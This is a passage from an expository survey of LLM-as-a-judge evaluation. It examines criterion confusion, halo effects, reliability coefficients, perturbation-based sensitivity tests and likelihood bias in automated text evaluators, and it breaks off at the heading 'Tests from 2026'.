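GPT-4's coherence scores correlated at 0.65 with expert coherence scores, but at 0.75 with both expert fluency and expert relevance. Its fluency scores also correlated more strongly with expert relevance and expert coherence than with expert fluency. Its consistency scores did correlate most strongly with expert consistency, by a clear margin, and its relevance scores with expert relevance, by a narrow one. The four matching correlations, shown in bold, average 0.68 and the other twelve average 0.63, so the criterion named in the prompt made surprisingly little difference. A paper that reported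 only the bold figures would hide this, because all four are respectable.

The individual gaps are less certain than they look, and the general lack of separation is better supported than any one of them. Seventeen systems form 136 pairs, and Kendall's correlation depends on how many of those pairs two sets of scores put in the same order. Without ties, 0.65 means about 112 pairs and 0.75 means 119, so the coherence result depends on roughly seven pairs of systems.

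The next table shows how closely each pair of criteria went together within one method. It includes the same judge run on GPT-3.5.

| Pair of criteria | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and relevance | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Coherence and consistency | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Consistency and fluency | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Consistency and relevance | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
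| Fluency and relevance | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

GPT-4's scores for coherence and relevance have a correlation of 0.90, but the experts' scores for the same criteria have a correlation of 0.69, so part of the overlap may come from the summaries or the definitions. GPT-4's correlation of 0.69 between coherence and consistency is harder to explain this way, because the experts' figure is 0.32. For consistency and fluency, GPT-4 separated the criteria about as well as the experts did.

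That last pair, fluency and consistency, is the one in the Berlin Wall example. GPT-3.5's consistency scores correlated at 0.66 with expert fluency and only 0.56 with expert consistency, as one would expect if it partly scored fluency when asked to score consistency. GPT-4's consistency scores correlated at 0.47 with expert fluency and 0.72 with expert consistency. Both models are now old, but the newer judges that Haldar and colleagues tested also grouped the criteria differently from the experts.

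A more specific score can be preferable even if it correlates less with the right criterion. Xiao and colleagues also tested SummaQA, a metric that checks how well a question-answering model can answer questions using only the summary. It tracked experts' consistency ratings slightly less well than GPT-4 did, but it responded to little else, so they considered it the more desirable measure of consistency. A drop in SummaQA's score probably reflects a loss of consistency, while a drop in GPT-4's coherence score could have several causes.

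### The experts' ratings also overlap

Xiao and colleagues also treated the three experts as three separate methods. Different experts' coherence ratings correlated with each other at 0.69 to 0.81. Each expert's coherence and relevance ratings correlated almost as strongly, at 0.65 to 0.71. The experts may have partly merged the two criteria, although SummEval defines them differently.

One expert's fluency ratings correlated at 0.53 and 0.63 with the other two experts' fluency ratings, but at 0.74 and 0.72 with their relevance ratings. A judge with those correlations would fail the same check that peers' ratings of intelligence failed. The experts also gave most summaries a 5 for fluency, so the systems' averages differ little and noise could easily reorder them. These problems with the experts' ratings may partly explain why GPT-4's fluency scores match them poorly.

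### What factor analysis adds

With three experts and four criteria, there are 66 correlations to compare, and noise affects all of them. Factor analysis considers them together. It looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced the whole pattern. In its simplest form, the model for one rating is:

rating = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + remainder

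A loading is how strongly the rating depends on a factor. The remainder is the part of the rating that the factors do not explain, including the expert's personal quirks and random error. If one factor explains nearly all the correlations between four criteria, the raters were effectively giving one score. An exploratory analysis uses the data to estimate the number of factors, while a confirmatory analysis tests a structure the researcher specified beforehand.

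Xiao and colleagues tested a four-factor model in which each rating depended only on the factor for its own criterion. The model fitted well, with one standard measure of misfit at 0.047, under the usual limit of 0.05. So the experts do seem to have rated four separate qualities, but the factors for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86, which means they share about three quarters of their variance (0.86² ≈ 0.74). The other pairs correlated at 0.51 to 0.68.

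The 0.86 is higher than the correlations in the earlier tables partly because noise weakens ordinary correlations and factor analysis removes it. The figures also differ in other ways, so the exact size of the gap means little. Xiao and colleagues suggest revisiting the definitions and the annotation guidelines, and checking whether the test set contains texts that are good on one criterion and poor on the other. The last suggestion seems especially relevant here, because a summary that sticks to the main story will tend to do well on both.

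Factor analysis can help to count the constructs, but researchers have to decide what each one represents. The calculation uses only the scores, so swapping the column headings "coherence" and "fluency" would not change the factors or the fit. What coherence and relevance have in common might be a focus on the main story, or simply how much the experts liked a summary.

Campbell and Fiske give an example of this ambiguity. A test covered mechanical and electrical facts, using both written and pictorial questions, and an analysis attributed 61% of the systematic variation to one general factor. This factor could have been useful knowledge from working in industry or skill at multiple-choice tests. Both explanations fit the result, but the first would support using the test to choose a technician and the second would count against it.

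### Does the overall verdict follow from the criterion scores?

Many judges also give an overall verdict, which should be related to their scores on the individual criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether it is on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. For each question, a judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same response.

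Feuer and colleagues used regression to predict each verdict from the five criterion scores. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The unexplained share for QwQ-32B was 52% when it reasoned first and about 60% when it didn't. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% with reasoning and up to 90% without. Allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria explained barely any more of the variation.

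Some unexplained variation is legitimate, because the prompt told the judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question. A judge might put more weight on correctness for a medical question than for a poem, and a regression with one fixed set of weights would miss that. Also, in the settings without reasoning that produced DeepSeek-R1-32B's worst results, 13% to 17% of its scores were missing or unreadable, and the procedure replaced them with ties. Still, these explanations seem unlikely to account for 90% of the variation. When that much is unexplained, a reader can infer very little from the verdict about the criteria listed beside it.

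Feuer and colleagues also found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93 and concluded that the judges could not meaningfully tell the criteria apart. Scoring each criterion separately changed the scores considerably but largely preserved the ranking of models.

The 0.93 figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. Even with a perfect judge, a model that can barely write a sensible answer would lose on correctness, completeness and style. The written criteria also overlap. "Correctness" covers typos and following instructions about style, and under the rubric given to judges, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Feuer and colleagues had no human ratings on the five criteria, so we can't know how much lower the correlations should have been.

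### Reliability depends on the texts too

Feuer and colleagues also reported each criterion's Cronbach's alpha, a reliability coefficient (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) that measures how closely the items in a test agree. The values for correctness, completeness and style were around 0.90 or higher. In September 2026, Zhu objected that researchers can mistake such coefficients for facts about the judge.

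Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the errors have a variance of 1 and the texts' true quality has a variance of 4, reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same judge makes errors of the same size on texts that are more alike, with a true variance of 1, reliability falls to 0.5.

Zhu showed this with the science answers and ten-item checklists described earlier. The version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct verdicts. A perfect marker would therefore have almost the same alpha as the judge, so alpha does not measure the judge's accuracy.

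The near-perfect match was partly luck. If the judge's errors had been independent, the coefficient would have averaged 0.470, but they tended to occur in the same answers, which made the verdicts look more consistent. In a simulation, judges with error rates of 10% and 20% produced coefficients of 0.451 and 0.457, because the second judge had more varied answers to mark. Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels, and reporting the judge's actual rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting items.

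This objection only partly applies to Feuer and colleagues. They compared judges on the same benchmark, so the choice of questions can't explain the differences between the judges' coefficients, but a higher coefficient still doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate judge. Zhu is more critical of *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. That paper varied the prompt's wording, which isolates something about the judge, but its reliability figure still depends on how much the samples differ. It found that understandability was the least reliable criterion for a set of chatbot replies, possibly because the model judged it poorly, or possibly only because nearly all the replies were understandable.

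Correlations between criteria also depend on which texts are scored. A judge's table of correlations is therefore comparable to a human table only if both cover the same texts, and preferably the same written criteria.

### LLM essay graders and trained human raters

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used twelve LLM judges to score student essays. All twelve scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, for a total of 0 to 1,000 per essay. Eleven also scored 1,400 English essays, each already scored by two trained people.

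The judges differed most in how harshly they marked overall. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. This 219-point gap is more than one full step on each of the five competencies. All twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would have seen almost no difference between them.

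On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judge was 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1%. Because eleven judges will span a wider range than two people, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large. Subtracting a constant from each judge's scores would not fully correct this. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges marked stronger essays down more than weaker ones, on another they didn't, and on the last they marked weaker essays down more.

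The halo results are much less clear. Sunkavalli first fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the competency's difficulty. Sunkavalli then subtracted the predictions from the actual scores and measured halo as the correlation between competencies in the remainders. If a rater scores an essay higher than the model predicts on every competency, the remainders rise together.

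On this measure, the judges averaged 0.264 on the Brazilian essays, and the trained raters averaged 0.148 on the English ones. That suggested the judges showed more halo, but the comparison mixed two languages and two sets of criteria. Sunkavalli then had eleven judges score two of the English sets on the same criteria as the human raters, and this time the human raters showed more halo.

| English essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two trained raters |
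|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge exceeded the human rater with the stronger halo on either set. But the human figures depend heavily on which raters the model includes. When it included only the human raters, their halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26. When it also included the judges, the same ratings gave 0.36 to 0.59. This is probably because eleven judges outnumber two people, so the model's estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the judges' scores. A person who rates an essay higher than the judges do will then appear to overrate it on every competency, which the calculation counts as halo. Comparing judges with people in the combined model would therefore favor the judges too much.

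Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, which seems right. The study provides strong evidence that these judges differed in severity far more than trained people do, but no good evidence that they had a stronger halo. The simple correlations between competencies would have been misleading. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges, but they were also high for the trained raters, at 0.54 to 0.74, and Sunkavalli attributes such correlations mainly to real differences in writing ability.

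### Making the human comparison fairer

Human ratings can show a halo effect too, and its size depends on how the ratings are collected. Campbell and Fiske describe a 1954 study by Borgatta that measured how popular 125 people were and how widely they liked others. When the same observers rated both traits in one task, the ratings correlated at 0.84 in group discussions and 0.73 in role play. When the two measures came from separate tasks, such as naming one's own friends and guessing other people's choices, the correlation was 0.47 or 0.32. The tasks also differed in other ways, so separating them may not explain the whole drop.

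SummEval's experts each scored all four criteria, so the correlation of 0.86 between their coherence and relevance factors may partly reflect a halo effect. Having different people score each criterion on a sample of the summaries would give a better estimate of how closely the qualities are related. Until someone does that, we can't rule out that a judge whose coherence and relevance scores correlate as strongly as the experts' has the same halo effect. The overlap between GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores is harder to explain this way, because the experts' scores for those two criteria were much less correlated, even though each expert scored both.

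## Changing one quality at a time to see which score moves

Correlations between criteria are hard to interpret because good texts tend to be good in several ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one quality of a text, leaving the others alone, and having the evaluator score both versions. Only the score for the changed quality should move.

Suppose a well-written answer correctly says that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Changing the year to 1991 makes the answer false but leaves the grammar intact, while scrambling the word order ruins the grammar and keeps the correct year. An accuracy score should fall only after the first edit. If it falls only after the second, it measures fluency, and if it falls about equally after both, it is closer to a measure of overall quality.

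### From software testing to evaluators

The method comes from behavioural testing in software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs for chosen inputs without looking at its code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it for language processing. An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the output unchanged, while a directional expectation test makes one that should move the output in a known direction.

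Some of their examples tested commercial programs that rate the sentiment of tweets to airlines. Swapping one place name for another should not affect the rating, but it changed 20.8% of Google's ratings. Adding an insult such as "You are lame." should not make the rating more positive, but Google's became more positive 34.6% of the time. Neither test needs labelled tweets, because the tester only has to know how the two ratings should compare.

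Researchers soon ran similar tests on evaluators. GO FIGURE (2021), for example, inserted growing numbers of factual errors into reference summaries. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROUGE sometimes gave the more corrupted summaries higher scores in this test. That is enough to reject ROUGE as a measure of factual accuracy. But a test that tracks only one score can't detect a judge that lowers all its scores whatever the error.

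### Eleven criteria and eighteen kinds of edit

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tracked the scores for every criterion at once. After reading about 300 papers, they settled on 11 criteria for natural language generation (NLG) and arranged them in a tree. Readability covers fluency, coherence, grammaticality and simplicity. Adequacy covers informativeness and faithfulness, and faithfulness covers non-contradiction and non-hallucination. Overall quality covers all of these. An edit that worsens one quality should lower the score for that quality and for any broader criterion that includes it, and leave the other scores unchanged.

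| Quality targeted | Edits |
|---|---|
| Fluency | repetition, passive voice, inverted word order |
| Coherence | wrong connectives, exchanged sentences |
| Grammaticality | wrong verb forms, exchanged words, spelling mistakes |
| Simplicity | uncommon phrases, complex sentences |
| Informativeness | abbreviation, vaguer terms, a deleted sentence |
| Non-hallucination | unsupported details, an unsupported extra sentence |
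| Non-contradiction | different entities, conflicting facts, negation |

One of the original texts summarises a chat in which Brian tells Josh that other tablets are better than Apple's. In the version with conflicting facts, Brian recommends Apple and warns Josh against Samsung. In the misspelled version, Josh "wantts" a tablet and doesn't "kno" which brand to choose.

Hu and colleagues started from 1,000 texts: 200 news summaries, 200 dialogue summaries, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data tables. GPT-4 wrote or improved all of them except the dialogue summaries. Simple rules produced four of the 18 kinds of edit, and GPT-4 produced the other 14 from ten handwritten examples of each. For each criterion separately, the judges wrote a short analysis of every text and then scored it from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged ten such scores. The originals scored around 5, so the largest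 possible drop was about 4 points.

Forty annotators then compared originals with edited versions and said whether each edit affected each criterion. When the criteria were defined in detail, the majority view matched the researchers' expectations for 94.4% of the combinations of edit and criterion. However, the annotators saw only four of the 1,000 source texts, and their 23,040 judgements were spread across 80 wordings of the criteria. The results support the reasoning behind the edits, but give much less assurance that GPT-4 carried out thousands of them cleanly.

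### What moved in GPT-3.5

The table shows how many points GPT-3.5's scores fell on five of the criteria.

| Edit | Fluency | Grammaticality | Coherence | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Exchanged sentences | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Deleted sentence | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Unsupported details | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
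| Conflicting facts | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 2.52 |
| Negation | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Conflicting facts lowered faithfulness by 3.49 points, as they should, but they also lowered fluency by 2.80, so a grammatical summary that contradicted its source scored only a little above 2 for fluency. GPT-3.5's fluency score therefore partly measured faithfulness, which is the reverse of the Berlin Wall case. Spelling mistakes lowered grammaticality by 3.65 and also lowered faithfulness, but only by 0.69.

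The Berlin Wall problem also appears in the row for negation. Spelling mistakes lowered the faithfulness score more than reversing a fact did (0.69 against 0.42). They lowered the non-contradiction score by 1.22, while an actual contradiction lowered it by 0.61. The comparison is not quite even, since the published example of negation reverses one statement and the example of misspelling damages five words. Still, someone using these scores to find unfaithful summaries would have found many whose only fault was spelling.

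Other edits barely lowered the scores GPT-3.5 gave for the qualities they damaged. Exchanging sentences lowered the coherence score by 0.15, and deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by 0.11.

GPT-4, which scored a fifth of the texts, detected more of the damage. The overall score it gave fell by 1.93 after a negation, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5, and by 0.77 after a deleted sentence, compared with 0.10. But it was worse at leaving scores unchanged when they should not have been affected, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus, an open model with 13 billion parameters trained on GPT-4's evaluations, did worst in both respects and barely distinguished between the criteria.

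Hu and colleagues also ran older metrics, which give only one overall score. Rescaled to five points, ROUGE fell by 1.46 when the sentences were reordered and by 0.14 when a negation reversed a fact. COMET-QE, a trained metric for translation, rose by 0.28 when the edit added unsupported details.

### Clearer instructions did little

To test whether vague prompts were the cause, Hu and colleagues tried five wordings of each criterion, from the bare name to a description of every score level. GPT-3.5's results were almost the same with all five, although its scores for different criteria were somewhat more alike when the description was short. The wording affected the annotators much more, and their agreement with the researchers' expectations rose from 76.8% with the name alone to 94.4% with a detailed definition. Even when the prompt named no criterion, GPT-3.5 lowered its scores for bad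 grammar and contradictions, so it seems to have applied a default standard of quality that the criterion only adjusted.

Hu and colleagues then told the models to score only the given criterion. They also had the models list the relevant problems before scoring, check and revise their own assessments, or read the definitions of the other criteria. Each instruction helped somewhat, but none helped reliably.

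On SummEval, Hu and colleagues found that adding scored examples lowered GPT-3.5's average correlation with the experts from 0.52 to 0.37 with one example and to 0.49 with five, while Calderon's team found that examples helped Gemini 1.5 Pro. The choice of examples may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues spread theirs evenly across the scores, whereas Calderon's team drew theirs at random, so those examples reflected how often the experts gave a 5.

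Another way to test whether a judge follows its criterion is to keep the text the same and reverse the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 1,000 health conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. A response that satisfies a criterion must fail its opposite, so the verdict should always change. It changed for 16.8% of the responses written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those written by a LLaMA model. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been exact opposites despite a manual check, but that seems unlikely to account for most of the unchanged verdicts.

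### Do newer judges still do this?

The models in Hu's study date from 2023, so its figures are out of date. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), which covers some of the same ground and tested models including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, found that judges tend to give similar scores on different criteria even when a text is objectively weaker on some of them. Scoring each criterion separately reduced the problem but cost more. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since Hu's judges scored one criterion at a time and still confused the criteria.

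Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025) followed up in *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* by adding errors to a text one at a time and checking whether 16 models could rank the increasingly flawed versions. This measures more finely whether a judge detects a loss of quality, but it doesn't show whether scores for unrelated qualities stay the same.

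Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, traced eight kinds of edit through the internal layers of two small open judges. The judges processed readability errors and factual errors somewhat differently, and usually gave lower ratings to swapped names and reversed meanings than to wrong tenses. So they have some internal basis for telling the errors apart. But the study kept only pairs in which the rating had changed, so it can't show how often the judges missed an error.

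None of these studies repeats the full grid of criteria and edits on 2026 models. Doing so would take few resources, and without it nobody can say how much of the spill-over between fluency and faithfulness remains.

### A judge that never changes its verdict

Two kinds of failure appear in Hu's results: scores that move when they shouldn't, and scores that stay still when they should move. Chen and colleagues, whose study of overreaching scientific claims came up earlier, measure them with two numbers:

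S = share of verdicts that stay the same after edits that should not matter

R = share of verdicts that change after edits that should matter

A judge that marks every claim as acceptable has an S of 1 and an R of 0, because no edit can change its verdict. A judge that reverses its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Neither judge is useful, and averaging S and R would give both 0.5.

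Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of S and R is possible. How often a judge keeps its verdict after harmless edits (S) doesn't constrain how often it changes its verdict after meaningful ones (R), because the two sets of edits are separate. Years of work on making judges ignore length, formatting and word order therefore don't guarantee any minimum value of R.

When a real judge grades claims on a scale and a cut-off turns each grade into a verdict, moving the cut-off can improve S while worsening R, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues had seven judges grade claims, and compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90. The last two columns give R separately for claims that the edit made broader and claims that it made more certain.

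| Judge | S | R | R, broader | R, more certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
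| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

Llama 4 Scout behaves almost like the judge that never changes its verdict. It would tie for first place in an ordinary robustness test, but it missed nine in ten of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R and still missed more than two in five. None of the seven was its developer's strongest model, so the results are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026 and better evidence about the cheap models that people often use to score many texts.

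Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, ran a similar two-sided test on somewhat different judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Some edits changed the judge's prompt or rubric, and others changed the text. On MT-Bench conversations, Gemma 3 4B was the most stable judge. Its score moved after less than 3% of harmless edits but fell after only about half of the harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's score moved after about 6% of harmless edits and fell after 63% to 65% of harmful ones.

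Their results on grade-school maths are more surprising. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the correct verdict on at least 96% of the unedited answers but detected only 41% to 55% of the harmful edits. A model classified the edits as harmful, so some of the misses may be defensible. But the gap is large, and the agreement figure alone would not have shown it.

### Broader claims and more certain claims

Chen and colleagues divide overclaiming into two kinds. A writer can make a claim broader, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all of them, or more certain, for example by changing "may improve" to "improves". On average, the judges' verdicts changed after 38.3% of the edits that broadened a claim and 26.2% of the edits that made it more certain. The difference is 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 19 points. All seven judges' verdicts changed more often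 after broadening edits, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 points.

| Edit | Kind | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier ("some" to "all") | broader | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | broader | 44.5% |
| Dropping the conditions of the result | more certain | 37.9% |
| Stating one observation as a general fact | broader | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | broader | 29.9% |
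| Adding an intensifier ("substantially") | more certain | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge ("may") | more certain | 21.0% |

Chen and colleagues predicted this gap before running the experiment, reasoning that removing a hedge leaves nothing for a judge to notice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judges missed added intensifiers almost as often, even though those are visible in the text.

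The grouping is also debatable. Dropping a result's conditions arguably makes the claim broader, since it then covers cases outside those conditions, and the judges detected that edit more often than two of the four "broader" ones. Chen and colleagues report that a different grouping, which separates explicit changes of scope from changes in wording such as "may" and "substantially", fits the results slightly better. The figures for individual edits are probably safer to rely on than the two averages. For anyone using such judges to check scientific summaries, the most useful figure is that the judges missed the removal of "may" about four times in five.

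According to the paper's abstract, asking a model to be accurate makes its claims narrower but more certain, which would explain why such prompts can increase overgeneralisation. Chen and colleagues have not yet run that experiment.

### Who decides that an edit should matter?

Both S and R depend on sorting the edits correctly, and the correct sorting depends on the criterion. For example, making a sentence more formal is harmless if the judge is scoring overclaiming, but not if it is scoring tone.

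Chen and colleagues had three annotators make this decision. Each compared all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. Two annotators chosen at random agreed 85% of the time. The researchers kept an edit only if a majority saw the intended effect, and kept a type of edit only if agreement on it reached 75%. This left 246 of the 288 edits that should matter and 96 of the 190 that should not.

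Most of the harmless edits that dropped out were of two types that made sentences longer. Agreement was 69% for padding and 40% for added explanation. At first, the model writing the padding kept inserting phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. A filter for such phrases largely fixed that, but the annotators still disagreed. One thought that a more precise description changed what the sentence claimed, and the other two almost never did. As a result, S includes no test of length, the surface feature that researchers most often say judges reward, and the true figure may be below 0.945.

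Using a model to sort the edits would have been cheaper but circular. An earlier version of the study kept an edit only if a model confirmed that it made the claim stronger. The model rejected all 12 edits that raised certainty, each time describing the change but classifying it as unimportant. Keeping only the edits that a model accepts would have made every judge look more sensitive than it was.

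Disagreement over definitions can also change which results count as failures in Hu's study. Under the researchers' tree, a statement that contradicts the source is not a hallucination, because the source can show that it is wrong. The annotators thought contradictions should also lower the non-hallucination score. GPT-3.5 lowered that score by 3.41 points in response to conflicting facts, which is a serious confusion under the researchers' definition but correct under the annotators'.

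In specialised fields, an expert needs to judge whether an edit changed more than the intended quality. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, kept only cases where the clinicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the edit. On these, rewriting a case in an uncertain tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on one triage question from 96.0% to 86.6%. Models may not be able to judge this themselves. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) found that LLM evaluators of radiology reports flagged too many discrepancies and were poor at separating clinically meaningful errors from harmless differences.

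### Edits that change more than one thing

It is hard to edit one quality of a text without changing others. When GPT-4 added unsupported details to Hu's texts, the simplicity score GPT-3.5 gave them fell by 1.10 points. This looks like spill-over, but the added clauses also made the sentences longer and more complicated, so some of the fall may be justified.

Gharsallah and colleagues built five versions of each answer, from a correct paraphrase to one full of errors, to test whether factuality scores fell as the errors increased. They found that LLM judges tracked the level of error less well than methods that split an answer into separate claims and check each one. In their published example, though, the second level of error changes "On this day" to "On that moment", which is also bad English. A judge that scores fluency would also lower its score there and get credit for noticing the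 errors. Having people rate the edited texts on the qualities that should not have changed would catch most such cases.

Artificial errors may also differ from those a judge will encounter in use. Gharsallah and colleagues note that all 889 errors in BUMP, a 2023 test set for summaries, were written by hand because model-made errors differed systematically from human ones. In their own check, two evaluators compared a model's edits with an expert's for 20 questions and rated 85% of the pairs as equally good or equally bad. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small. In Hassell's study, switching the model that wrote the edits changed the detection rate for harmful edits by 7.5 percentage points on average, but changed the share of harmless edits that altered a verdict by only 0.5 points. Detection rates from studies that used different edits are therefore not directly comparable.

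R also depends on the grading scale. If a judge lowers its grade slightly but the grade stays on the same side of the cut-off, the verdict doesn't change and the edit counts as a miss. A finer scale helps only if the judge makes real use of it. GLM-4.7-Flash's grades allowed only two usable cut-offs. Claude Haiku 4.5's allowed nine, but when it graded the same item again, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. Such noise can look like sensitivity, which is one reason to read R alongside S. Claude's verdict changed after about 8% of harmless edits and 56% of meaningful ones, so random changes can explain only a small part of the second figure.

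## Evaluators that follow surface features of the text

In Hu's experiments, GPT-3.5 lowered its faithfulness score more for spelling mistakes than for a reversed fact. This pattern would arise if its scores partly depended on how probable the text is. The misspelling in "Josh wantts a tablet" makes the text improbable, while adding "not" to a sentence usually changes its probability little. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but other researchers have measured how closely evaluators' scores follow a text's probability, its length and how much it copies.

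### Likelihood and perplexity

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It can also compute the probability of each token in a finished text, given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the text's likelihood. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their likelihood is 1/64.

Longer texts have lower likelihoods, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the n tokens:

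perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

The perplexity of the three tokens above is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

A story's perplexity depends on what the model reads before it. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), a model gave the one-word story "Silence" a perplexity of about 490 when it read the story without its writing prompt. The researchers then put the prompt before every story so that short texts would not seem unpredictable merely for being short.

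A language model used as a judge has been trained to assign high probability to text like its training data, and it predicts the score token with the same network. The probability it assigns to a text could therefore affect the score it gives. That would be a problem for criteria about meaning, because changing the word order of a sentence can change its probability without changing what it claims.

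### Early measurements

In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B overrate probable texts and underrate improbable ones, compared with human annotators. The models scored English descriptions of structured data and corrected versions of ungrammatical sentences. They put the model and human scores on the same scale, subtracted the human score from the model's, and correlated the difference with the text's log-likelihood. A positive correlation means that the model has this bias.

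On the descriptions, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2. It was highest for relevance (0.43 and 0.28) and lower for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). Ohi and colleagues suggest that likelihood does less harm on criteria that concern only the text, because likelihood is closely related to those criteria. But GPT-3.5's highest correlation in the study, 0.46, was for the grammar of the corrected sentences, which also concerns only the text.

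The measurement has weaknesses. Likelihoods were not available for GPT-3.5, so the researchers used Llama 2's instead. Their formula also uses total likelihood without dividing by length, so some of the apparent bias may be length bias.

Showing the judge eight examples on which it had been most biased, with the human scores filled in, reduced its bias. GPT-3.5's bias on the descriptions fell from 0.38 to 0.32, and the correlation between its scores and human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The original prompts also contained eight examples, but these were chosen at random, so the improvement came from the choice of examples.

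*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compares GPT-4's ratings with those of SummEval's experts. The table shows the average perplexity of the summaries each rated 2 and of those each rated 5.

| Criterion | GPT-4, rated 2 | GPT-4, rated 5 | Experts, rated 2 | Experts, rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
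| Consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

The experts also gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, so the pattern in GPT-4's scores is not all bias. On fluency, the drop in perplexity between the two ratings was about the same for GPT-4 (1.44) as for the experts (1.32). On coherence, the drop was 2.81 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for the experts.

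GPT-4 even tended to give higher coherence ratings to summaries of news articles with lower perplexity. Summaries it rated 5 came from articles with an average perplexity of 6.51, and those it rated 2 came from articles averaging 8.32. The corresponding averages for the experts' ratings were 7.63 and 7.67, so there is no sign that unusual articles are harder to summarise coherently.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports a similar result for judges choosing between two answers. The verdicts of all the models tested varied with perplexity more than people's did, whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Some apparent self-preference may therefore be a preference for predictable text.

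### Tests from 2026

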